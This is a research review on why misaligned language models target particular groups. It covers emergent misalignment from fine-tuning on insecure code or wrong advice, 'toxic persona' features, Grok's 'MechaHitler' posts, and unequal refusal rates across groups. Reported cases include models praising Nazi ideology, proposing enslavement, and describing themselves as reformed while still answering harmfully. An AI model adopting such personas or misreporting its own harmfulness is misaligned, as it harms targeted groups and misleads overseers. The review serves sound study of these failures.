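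With this score, "terrorist", "bomb" and "attacks" came near the top of the negative list for Arabs, and "generosity" and "hospitality" appeared on the positive list. Udagawa and colleagues report that the score matches an existing list of common stereotypes better than word counts alone do. At least for Arabs, the web text contains the stereotype that later appeared in models' outputs.

### Why the most negative regard went to white people

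White people had the highest share of negative sentences of any racial group, at over 20%. If this share measured hatred, models would be expected to attack white people more than Black or Arab people, but there is little evidence of that in the main experiments.

The negative list for white people suggests a different reading of the result, because it includes "supremacist", "racists", "mob" and "murdered". Udagawa and colleagues give the example of a news report about three white men who made racist comments as they assaulted someone. The report rightly presents the men negatively, but it expresses no hatred of white people. A similar pattern may explain Berg and Rosenblatt's results for white people, which mixed hatred of them with white supremacy.

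The list for Black people has the opposite problem. It includes "shot", "fatally", "breathe", "misconduct" and "falsely", which look like words from reports about police violence and wrongful accusations. In many of those sentences, Black people are probably the victims. Negative regard therefore covers accounts of harm done by members of a group, accounts of harm done to them, and abuse directed at them. The explanation depends on the amount of abuse, and negative regard gives only a loose upper estimate of that.

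The researchers analysed at most 100,000 sentences per group, which is sensible for comparing regard but removes most of the difference in frequency between common and rare groups. Their figures can therefore help predict named-target rates, but not free-choice shares. Their regard classifier also learned from Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, and may have copied its prejudices about which sentences are negative.

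Udagawa and colleagues then tested a remedy by removing negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the text about each group. Afterward, "supremacist" appeared in sentences about white people at 19% of its former rate. In sentences about Arabs, "assaults" fell to 26% of its former rate and "terrorist" to 46%, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common.

Removing nearly all the negative sentences left the word "terrorist" at almost half its old rate, so many of the sentences that link Arabs with terrorism must be neutral in tone. A model could still learn the link from them. Because of the cost, nobody pretrained a model on the rebalanced text, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the text would change a model's hostility.

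### Removing text can raise stereotype density

Filters can alter the balance in the other direction. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of pretraining text for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It was rare in all of them, and made up 0.007% of documents in one, RedPajama. The true share may be lower, since human annotators often found no features of the variety in texts that the automatic search selected, some of which were just lists of search terms and rappers' names.

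The researchers also tested 16 filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality text. Most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans.

This work is about how a community writes, not what others write about it, so it doesn't measure stereotype density. But a filter that discards a community's everyday writing may also discard many ordinary sentences about that community. In the earlier example, 10,000 sentences about Y were hostile and 40,000 were not. If a filter removed half of the non-hostile sentences and none of the hostile ones, the density would rise from 20% to 33%. The free-choice prediction would stay the same, because the number of hostile sentences wouldn't change.

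Deas and colleagues also asked three speakers of the variety to judge the texts in C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl. More than 25% of the texts seemed unsuitable for a model to produce and likely to reinforce stereotypes. That figure calls for caution because the three annotators, who had all studied linguistics, agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict. Any measure of stereotype density for other groups is likely to have the same problem.

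### Models tuned on novels from different decades

Counting words in a training text can show only that the text contains a pattern a model could learn. A better test is to change the text and see whether the output changes. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, using BookPAGE, their collection of 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019.

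They divided the novels by decade and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B (2024), Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) and Mixtral 8x7B (2023) on each decade separately. The models then completed sentences about people in various roles. One sentence was about a person accused of defacing a public monument and stopped just before naming that person's religion. Each model completed every sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions.

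After the tuning, 23% of the names of people, places and organisations in the 1950s novels turned up in Llama's answers to a set of test prompts, up from under 1%.

Madhusudan and colleagues report that negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% with novels of the 1990s to 38% with novels of the 2000s, and they suggest the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a likely reason. Both percentages come only from Llama's answers to the monument prompt. The rise is six more answers out of 50, which chance could easily produce. The share had also doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s, long before the attacks. With the same prompt and decades, Gemini's share rose only from 20% to 24%, and Mixtral's fell from 44% to 36%.

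The result is more interesting alongside Llama's answers to two other prompts, one about the religion of a credit card fraudster and the other about the religion of volunteers who give food to the needy.

| Decade of the novels | Vandal is Muslim | Fraudster is Muslim | Food volunteers are Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 22% | 0% | 16% |
| 1960s | 34% | 20% | 14% |
| 1970s | 18% | 12% | 12% |
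| 1980s | 36% | 38% | 20% |
| 1990s | 26% | 42% | 10% |
| 2000s | 38% | 72% | 22% |
| 2010s | 48% | 40% | 42% |

The jump from 42% to 72% for the fraudster is too large to be easily explained by chance, so it supports the researchers' conclusion better than their headline figure. Mixtral's share for the same prompt also rose, from 38% to 54%. But Llama's Muslim volunteers also became more common, and by the 2010s were almost as common as its Muslim vandals. If the later novels simply mention Islam more often, the model would name it more often in every role, good or bad.

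The model picks which religion to name, so the prompts measure something close to a free-choice share. Its answers depend on how often the training text mentions each religion as well as on how hostile the text is towards it. Separating the two would require counting how often each decade's novels mention Islam and how many of those mentions are negative.

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the biases come mainly from the novels, since three different models gave similar answers after the same tuning. Their argument holds for some roles, such as the nurse, whom all three models usually described as a woman, but not for the fraudster. Averaged over the decades, Llama named Islam in 32% of its answers about the fraudster and Mixtral in 31%, but Gemini did so in only 2%. Since all three were tuned on the same novels, something else must explain the gap, possibly Gemini's earlier training or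 its higher temperature setting.

The study also measures stereotyped associations, which are much milder than the attacks in the later experiments. Its results for Jews don't match those experiments. Llama named Judaism as the vandal's religion in 16% of its answers with novels of the 1950s, and never with novels of the 2000s or 2010s. Bestselling fiction is therefore an unlikely source of the antisemitism in the altered GPT-4o, though it is only a small part of such models' training data.

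### Models trained only on old text

A model fine-tuned on old prose has usually already learned from the modern web. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that the modern influence remains detectable after fine-tuning on period prose. The fine-tuned models fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell their output from authentic text. A cleaner test needs a model that has never learned from modern text.

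Several such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on English text from before 1931 and calls such models "vintage". Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library.

The most relevant result so far comes from models trained on Polish text. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models from scratch on about 3.1 billion words printed between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals. Kocur warns that the models reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements.

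Old text alone is enough to make a model write antisemitic statements, since these models did so in the absence of many other possible causes. They did not learn from internet forums or from the propaganda of the 1930s. Kocur removed documents containing words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo" from the collection, and estimates that later text from one source, a library of transcribed literary works, makes up at most about 0.4% of the whole collection. The models only continue text, so they have no safety training that could protect some groups better than others.

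A warning without rates does not show whether training on old text makes a model single out Jews. A fair comparison would need the same prompts about other groups that Polish writers of the time disliked. The models are also tiny by current standards, with at most 349 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). But training them cost only about $104, so other researchers could afford to repeat the work with texts from different periods or languages.

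The pre-1931 model allows a better test because the developers also provide a modern model for controlled comparisons. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, the two have the same design and were trained with the same amount of computation. A researcher could give both models the same openings and count how often their output attacks each group. If the old model's output attacked Jews as often as the modern model's, writing from before 1931 would be enough to explain the concentration. If only the modern model's output concentrated on Jews, the cause would have to lie in later text.

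Such a test would need some care. Luo and colleagues note that the pre-1931 model correctly identified the American president of 1936, so its training data must include some later text. They also warn that using modern models to train a historical model to follow instructions brings in modern attitudes, which is a reason to test the base version.

Old writing is also unlikely to shape a modern model through frequency alone, because these collections are small relative to modern training data. Luo and colleagues gathered 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from two centuries of English, while developers now train large models on trillions. To shape a model, old writing would have to be unusually hostile, either on subjects where there is little other text or in a style that a prompt happens to resemble.

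### An old stereotype in modern models

Some evidence suggests that modern models reproduce an old stereotype of Jews. *From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, 2026), a paper in *American Psychologist*, studied the characters a model invented rather than asking for its opinion of Jews. Several news outlets reported in 2026, based on this paper, that AI models give Jewish characters stereotyped personalities.

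The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produce 252 names for Jewish and non-Jewish Americans aged 18 to 80 and then write a biography of about 100 words for each. They removed the names and any mention of religion, then had the characters rated on dozens of traits. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the raters were GPT-4 Turbo, a DeepSeek model and 378 people.

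The characters with Jewish names were portrayed as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less likable. Psychologists had already found this combination of high competence and low warmth in people's stereotypes of Jews. The Jerusalem Post reports that the findings also held for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral.

The researchers next asked the models which famous fictional characters fit the profile. The answers included Walter White, the chemist turned drug lord of *Breaking Bad*, and Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*. When the researchers asked which social groups people associate with these characters' traits, three models all named Jews. This step is weak evidence, because the researchers had told the models that the subject was prejudice. A model that can recount the history of antisemitism would probably give that answer whether or not it reproduced the stereotype elsewhere.

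The biographies are stronger evidence, though the instructions may have pushed the model toward stereotypes. The Jerusalem Post writes that GPT-4 Turbo had to imagine itself as a novelist good at matching names to character traits. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) gives Ethan Katz and Noah Weiss as examples of the Jewish names, and Tyler Johnson and Kyle White as examples of the comparison names. Some of these names may suggest social class as well as religion, and class could account for part of the difference in privilege and competence.

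Gutman and Gilead attribute the pattern to stereotypes in the training text. This is reasonable, because the profile resembles the greed and scheming that PaLM 2 attributed to Jews in its openly hateful outputs. But they didn't measure any training text, so they can't say how common the stereotype is there or whether the models exaggerate it.

The profile also doesn't explain why Jews are attacked so often. The Jerusalem Post notes that East Asians are also stereotyped as high in competence and low in warmth, yet they were not a leading target in any of the main experiments. The difference may come from the conspiracy theories and calls for violence that accompany the stereotype of Jews, which a study of polite biographies would not detect.

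### A clinical model that did not follow its text

To find out whether a model exaggerates its training text, researchers have to measure both the model and the text, as a 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT did. ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model trained on hospital discharge summaries, fills in missing words in sentences. The audit varied the patient's race and gender in sentences from clinical notes and checked how the probability of particular words changed. It then compared the direction of each change with how often the word appeared in notes about patients in those groups.

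The clearest example is the word "refused", which appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients. ClinicalBERT nevertheless assigned "refused" a lower probability for a Black patient than for a white patient, the opposite of what would be expected if it mirrored its training text.

The audit included 12 comparisons of this kind, covering four words and three groups of patients. In 7 of them, the model's association was the opposite of what the frequencies in the text would suggest. In a second test, of words such as "requested" and "agreed", this was true of 7 of the 8 significant results. The audit's conclusion is that the biases come mostly from the model and not from its data.

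That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If the model's associations were unrelated to the word counts, about 6 of the 12 directions would disagree by chance, so 7 disagreements are evidence that the counts predict the associations poorly, but not that the model reverses them. The 8 results in the second test also aren't independent, because three of the words are counted twice, once for Black men and once for Black women, against the same frequency in the text.

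The counts are also very small. Every frequency for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests that the notes about them contained only about 2,100 words and each occurrence added 4.76. By the same reasoning, the notes about Hispanic patients contained about 2,400 words. If so, 8 of the 12 comparisons rest on no more than three occurrences of the word, and one more note about an uncooperative patient could change the result.

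The audit's figures for Black patients are also inconsistent. In one place, "compliance" is more frequent in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients, and in another it is less frequent. The second set of figures would give 6 contradictions out of 12, exactly the number expected by chance.

ClinicalBERT also builds on BERT, a general model already trained on books and Wikipedia, so an association that contradicts the hospital notes may come from that earlier text. If so, predictions based on only one part of a model's training could be wrong, but the contradiction would not show that the association has no source in the training text.

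The audit has limited bearing on hate. Hospital notes contain little abuse, "refused" is not an insult, and a model that fills in single words never has to select a target. The audit is relevant to the assumption that models mirror their text, which underlies the prediction for groups X and Y. Simple word counts also ignore context, as noted in the audit, and a model's prediction depends heavily on the surrounding sentence. A count of hostile sentences about Jews, Muslims or women would have the same problem unless the researchers counted them in text similar to the prompts.

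## The character explanation: a hostile persona brings its own hatreds

A model's next words depend on who seems to be speaking as well as on the subject. According to the character explanation, an altered model writes as a recognisable kind of speaker, such as a neo-Nazi or an internet troll, and attacks the people that speaker usually attacks, rather than drawing evenly on everything it has learned about a group.

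The character comes from the training text, so this explanation partly refines the training-text explanation by adding a claim about which text matters. If an alteration makes a model write like a neo-Nazi, its hostility should target the groups that neo-Nazi writing targets, even if most of its training text about those groups is harmless.

### How insecure code could lead to a bad character

In pretraining, a model learns to write as many kinds of speaker, including liars, bullies and villains. Later training makes a helpful assistant the usual speaker. Fine-tuning on insecure code then rewards answers that a helpful assistant would rarely give. The model could fit those answers by learning only to put security holes in code, or by becoming more like a speaker who harms people in general. The second change would also bring in that speaker's other habits, including any hatred of particular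 groups.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this. If *c* is a character and *D* is the set of training answers, then

*p(c | D)* ∝ *p(c)* × *p(D | c)*,

which means that a character becomes more probable if it would have been likely to write those answers. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of tasks, and a 1% probability that it is a malicious one, who does so in 80%. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 45%, and a second raises it to 98%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it could have a similar effect.

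The best evidence for this account is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned. A careful programmer would also write insecure code for a security class, so the answers no longer suggest malice. If the code itself caused the misalignment, changing the requests should have made little difference.

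In another experiment, the same researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on 14,927 of the sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This model also gave misaligned answers, mainly when questions were formatted like the training data. The sequences contained no hateful claims, so any in the model's answers had to come from earlier training.

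This account doesn't make clear why the model adopts a malicious persona rather than an incompetent one, since incompetent programmers also write insecure code. Part of the answer may lie in the type of mistake. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Some of the advice was obviously wrong, often cartoonishly so, and some was subtly wrong. Models trained on the obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers to other questions, as if the training had suggested a joking persona.

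Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. When they rewarded o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became misaligned too. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models' written reasoning included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

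### Why the broad change is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the narrow rule with the general change. The researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to the same general direction inside the model, which is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

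A model can also learn the narrow task alone, but only after the researchers added a KL divergence loss to the training objective. This loss is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference, such as the original model. Without it, the model learned the general behavior.

Soligo and colleagues give three reasons why training favours the general solution over the narrow rule. The general solution had a lower loss, so it fitted the training examples better. It was also more stable, in that small disturbances to the model damaged it less. And it had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, so it probably corresponds to a distinction that the model already used, while the narrow rule is useful almost nowhere outside the training examples.

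These results explain why misalignment spreads, but not which groups it affects. A general direction for bad behavior could make a model treat every group equally badly.

### What the misalignment rates count

The same problem affects the rates of misaligned answers that Betley and colleagues reported, about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. Their eight questions covered subjects such as boredom, quick money and an unhappy marriage, and only the one about gender roles directly concerned particular groups. Answers that recommend hiring a hitman or support AI enslaving humanity count as misaligned, but they don't attack an ethnic or religious group.

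The misalignment rates therefore can't be read as rates of hate speech. The praise of Nazi ideology shows that the altered model could adopt a persona known for hating particular groups, but the published percentages don't measure how often it did. GPT-4.1 could have produced more than twice as many misaligned answers as GPT-4o but still fewer attacks on Jews.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) includes stereotypes and insults among its 320 test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the trivia and to 0.39 after the code. These numbers are high partly because the researchers scored each prompt by the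 worst of ten answers.

The altered models also described themselves as more harmful, which fits a change of character better than a collection of separate harmful behaviors. Across 15 original, misaligned and realigned models, the correlation between harmfulness and self-description was 0.79. Retraining the trivia models on correct answers lowered average self-rated harm from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The smaller models in particular described themselves as reformed while still giving many harmful answers. A model's self-description is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will treat a group.

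### Persona features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then steered the model with each one by adding that feature's direction to the model's activity while it wrote.

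Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment, and the researchers called the strongest one "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error in the main set of fine-tuned models.

The text that most strongly activates this feature is largely quotations from morally dubious people. Published examples include airmen joking about their attacks during the Second World War and an article about an award for the worst sexist remarks. The feature also activates on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt a character without rules. It distinguished these from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

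Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues found that different features led to different kinds of bad behavior. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), repeated much of this work on four smaller open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made between 17% and 35% of their answers misaligned. The researchers then amplified individual features in models fine-tuned on good advice. The character of the strongest feature varied from model to model.

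| Model | Strongest feature, as the researchers named it | Misaligned answers when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

The researchers next ran a million web documents through the models to find text that activated these features. Villains, domination and abuse came up repeatedly, often in blogs, political opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. The developers haven't published the models' training text, so these documents are only examples of the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

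Training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the rate for Gemma 3 to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. In villainous prose the villain could be any speaker, but in a harmful answer to a user's question it is the assistant.

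*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about this picture. It reports that misalignment is very sensitive to small details of the training data, and it finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. A few good examples seemed to cure an altered model almost immediately, as they had for Wang and colleagues, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a model has simply switched characters. The steering experiments are harder to dismiss, because they change the behavior directly.

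### Does the character determine the target?

The character explanation can predict targets only if the character is specific, such as a neo-Nazi, whose enemies are known. Someone who is merely evil may hate everyone. If the altered GPT-4o were a general villain, it should have been about equally hostile to every group named in a question. AE Studio found that its hostility differed greatly between groups, so the explanation also needs either a more specific character or an influence from the training text.

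The published samples from Wang and colleagues also vary in their targets. When the researchers amplified the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o proposed to go back in time to enslave and kill more of the native population of North America. Its answer to another question treated women and children as property. None of the three samples mentions Jews. They read more like a comic-book tyrant or a colonial slaver than a neo-Nazi, though three samples are far too few to rank the targets.

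A model can also write as more than one character. In that case, the free-choice share for a group *g* is

*share(g)* = Σ *w(c)* × *s(g | c)*,

where *w(c)* is the proportion of hostile outputs written as character *c* and *s(g | c)* is the proportion of that character's attacks that target the group. These invented figures describe three characters.

| | Neo-Nazi | Misogynist troll | Would-be tyrant |
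|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that target Jews | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Attacks that target women | 10% | 60% | 10% |

If the neo-Nazi writes 20% of the hostile outputs, the troll 50% and the tyrant 30%, women receive 35% of the attacks and Jews 17%. If the proportions are instead 60%, 20% and 20%, Jews receive 38% and women 20%. The ranking reverses though the characters are the same. Someone who can choose the proportions after seeing the results can therefore explain almost any ranking. The explanation predicts a particular ranking only if researchers measure the characters separately.

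No one has done this for the altered GPT-4o, whose answers followed no single bigoted ideology. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely than those trained on bad advice to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, themes closer to the tyrant persona than to the neo-Nazi one.

A mixture of characters could explain why AE Studio's model produced both hatred of white people and white supremacy. Vetter and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2, where three features each produced a different kind of answer to the same prompt. One produced declarations of world domination, another produced rules for how men and women should behave, and the third produced the rhetoric of a mass movement. A fine-tuned model in which several such features are active could write as a white supremacist in one answer and as an enemy of white people in the next.

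This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. A model with a general tendency to write something shocking could also produce both kinds of answer, because a question about white people is associated with both racist movements and hostility to white people. The character explanation would have more support if the hatreds appeared in the expected combinations, for example if answers that praise white supremacy also attacked Jews and Black people more often than answers that express hatred of white people did.

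Some evidence suggests that the original model influences where misalignment appears after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies across questions and that they could predict the scores for individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. If the same is true of questions about different groups, part of the skew was already present, and the fine-tuning mostly revealed it. A pre-existing hostile character would produce this pattern, but so would hostile associations that belong to no character.

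### Characters assigned by a prompt

With a persona prompt, the researcher chooses the model's character and doesn't have to guess which one it has adopted. Vetter and colleagues cite several studies showing that personas change a model's social biases and how often it refuses. In some of these studies, naming a well-known villain was enough to make a model behave badly. Other work found that safety training limits how faithfully a model can play a malevolent character.

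Liu and colleagues found that toxicity depended on the pairing of persona and target group, which fits the idea that characters have their own hatreds. The best test would change only the persona, keeping the prompts and target groups fixed, and compare which groups received the most hostility. If a neo-Nazi persona were most hostile to Jews and a misogynist persona to women, the character would explain much of the targeting. If every persona were most hostile to the same groups, the cause would more likely be the training text or the safeguards.

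Refusals could distort such a test. A model may refuse to play a neo-Nazi but still play a rude comedian, so most of the remaining hostile outputs would come from the milder characters.

### What xAI changed before Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok's posts of July 2025 are the best-known case of a deployed chatbot taking on a hostile character. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok took the name "MechaHitler" from a video game villain. It also accused an account of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood, pointed to the account's Jewish surname and added stereotypes about Jews. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, Grok named Hitler and presented him as an answer to anti-white hatred.

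Early reports focused on the instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added the weekend before and removed that Tuesday. xAI later blamed a set of old instructions instead. According to the copy of its statement on the website *groks instructies*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added them to the system that handles posts on X. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on the platform.

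xAI tested the instructions and blamed three lines in particular, which Willison (2025) also quotes. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. In a letter to members of Congress the following month, which Jewish Insider obtained, the company called the episode "a bug, plain and simple".

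xAI also wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is a claim about what had changed, and it is compatible with the model supplying most of the content. None of the added instructions mentioned Jews, Hitler or white people. The American lawmakers who wrote to xAI made a similar point when they asked whether the posts reflected patterns in the training data, as Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reports.

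Their question was a challenge, not a finding, and the same is true of the commentary by David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of technology, in JTA's *The antisemitic spree by Elon Musk’s Grok xAI makes it clear*. Kalman connects Grok's antisemitic posts with research showing that different kinds of bad behavior tend to appear together. The comparison is reasonable, but the posts weren't emergent misalignment in the strict sense, because by xAI's account nobody had fine-tuned the model on a narrow task.

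Grok's posts fit the character explanation well in one respect, because instructions to be blunt and engaging produced a whole set of neo-Nazi habits, including moving from a complaint about anti-white hatred to an attack on Jews. Grok had earlier called a gesture by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, fascist, so the posts probably didn't express a fixed attitude.

The choice of target is harder to interpret. Neo-Nazi accounts were provoking Grok, which had instructions to match their tone, and in those threads the users had already chosen the target. The post about the surname looks more like Grok's own choice, though an earlier post in the thread could have prompted it. Counting how often Grok mentioned Jews before any user did would distinguish the targets it introduced from those users supplied. xAI could probably do this, since it re-created the threads to test its repair.

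### Changing what the training text says about AI

If models learn their characters from text, developers might prevent a hostile one by changing that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in thousands of situations.

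| Text about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| More about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| More about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after the models were trained to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unchanged text made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good AI. A small amount of text can therefore strongly affect how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

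Later fine-tuning may undo good conduct even when it is the model's default. Pretraining text about well-behaved AI gives the assistant a better example to follow but doesn't remove the human villains, and the persona features in the work of Vetter and colleagues responded to villains and domination in general. Fine-tuning on insecure code could still make the assistant take on one of those characters. That would show that good examples of AI are not enough to prevent emergent misalignment, but pretraining text could still affect which groups the altered model attacks.

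Stories about AI describe the speaker, so they could change how often a hostile character appears, while conspiracy theories about Jews could change whom that character attacks. Tice and colleagues tested choices about matters such as deception and seeking power, not attitudes to ethnic or religious groups. A model trained on more positive stories about AI might produce hostile text much less often and still aim the same share of it at Jews.

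## The safety-training explanation: some groups are better protected than others

The safety-training explanation attributes part of the skew to safety training that protects some groups better than others. A model may have learned equally vile claims about two groups but repeat them about only one, because its safety training taught it to refuse requests about the other.

A model trained on examples of refusals could learn to refuse any request to demean people, or it could learn a narrower rule, to refuse requests for insults that mention Muslims or Jews. If nearly all the examples concern a few groups, both rules fit them equally well, and the difference appears only when someone asks the model to demean another group.

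### Refusals by three models from 2024

Khorramrouz and Levy inserted 41 groups into their harmful requests: five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused requests about some of these groups more often than requests about others.

| | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, then atheists and Christians |
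| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |

Mexicans were among the top three nationalities for every model. The others near the top included Chinese people and Iranians for GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese people for Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians for Gemini. All three models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people, but the orientation with the lowest compliance differed by model.

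These differences were statistically significant for every model and type of group except gender in GPT-4o. Khorramrouz and Levy report a p-value of 0.087 for that comparison in their main text and 0.209 in an appendix, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test treats the answers as unrelated, although every group received the same 800 requests. A test that compared answers to matching requests would be more sensitive, so the nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that GPT-4o treats the genders alike.

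The refusal rates are probably accurate. A keyword search identified about 72% of the responses as full refusals, and each model then sorted the rest of its own answers. Two people checked 500 of the labels, which scored about 98% for full refusals but only about 55% for compliance and for partial refusals. The labels are therefore reliable for identifying full refusals, but not for determining whether a hateful answer came with a disclaimer.

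Setting Gemini's adjustable filter to block high-risk content made little difference to its answers, which suggests that most of its refusals came from training and not from that filter. In PaLM 2, by contrast, a filter blocked requests about religions more often than requests about ethnic groups.

### Prompts that name two identities

If a model refuses because it recognises the name of a protected group, one such name in a prompt should usually be enough to trigger a refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy tested 24 combinations of identities, such as Mexican transgender men, in half of the templates, adding 9,600 prompts.

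The results mostly fit this idea. When a combination joined an often-refused identity with a rarely refused one, its refusal rate differed significantly from the rate for the rarely refused identity alone, but not from the rate for the often-refused identity alone. Adding a transgender identity to a rarely refused nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate substantially, and in GPT-4o some of these combinations had higher rates than transgender people alone.

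When two often-refused identities were combined, their refusal rates usually averaged out to something between the two rather than adding up. When two rarely refused identities were combined, the refusal rate was the lower of their separate rates if one was "men" and the higher if one was "women". A simple list of protected words would not produce this difference between men and women, so the models must have learned something more graded.

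Khorramrouz and Levy did not study the training data behind these refusals. The safety-training explanation also requires evidence that the training examples favour the same groups and that this imbalance changes what a model refuses.

### The groups that datasets and policies name

Commercial developers rarely publish their safety-training examples, so most of the evidence comes from public datasets. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets for detecting hateful communication, from papers published up to March 2022. Race was a named target in 38% of them, gender in 35%, religion in 32% and sexuality in 22%. Few covered age, body image or social class. These datasets are for training classifiers, not chatbots, but a classifier can serve as a safety filter.

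Such lists can understate what a dataset contains. Yu and colleagues searched 15 widely used datasets for words that identify a target. Up to 16% of the texts with a detected target concerned a category the creators had not planned to cover. A neglected group may therefore get some coverage by accident.

Chatbot safety data focuses on similar groups. *ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) is a safety test of more than 45,000 prompts, published along with examples for safety training. Its hate section has separate categories for women, ethnic groups, LGBTQ+ people, disabled people, poor people, body shape and religion. The ethnic groups it lists as examples are Black people, Asians, Native Americans, Latinos, Jews, Muslims, Chinese people and Mexicans.

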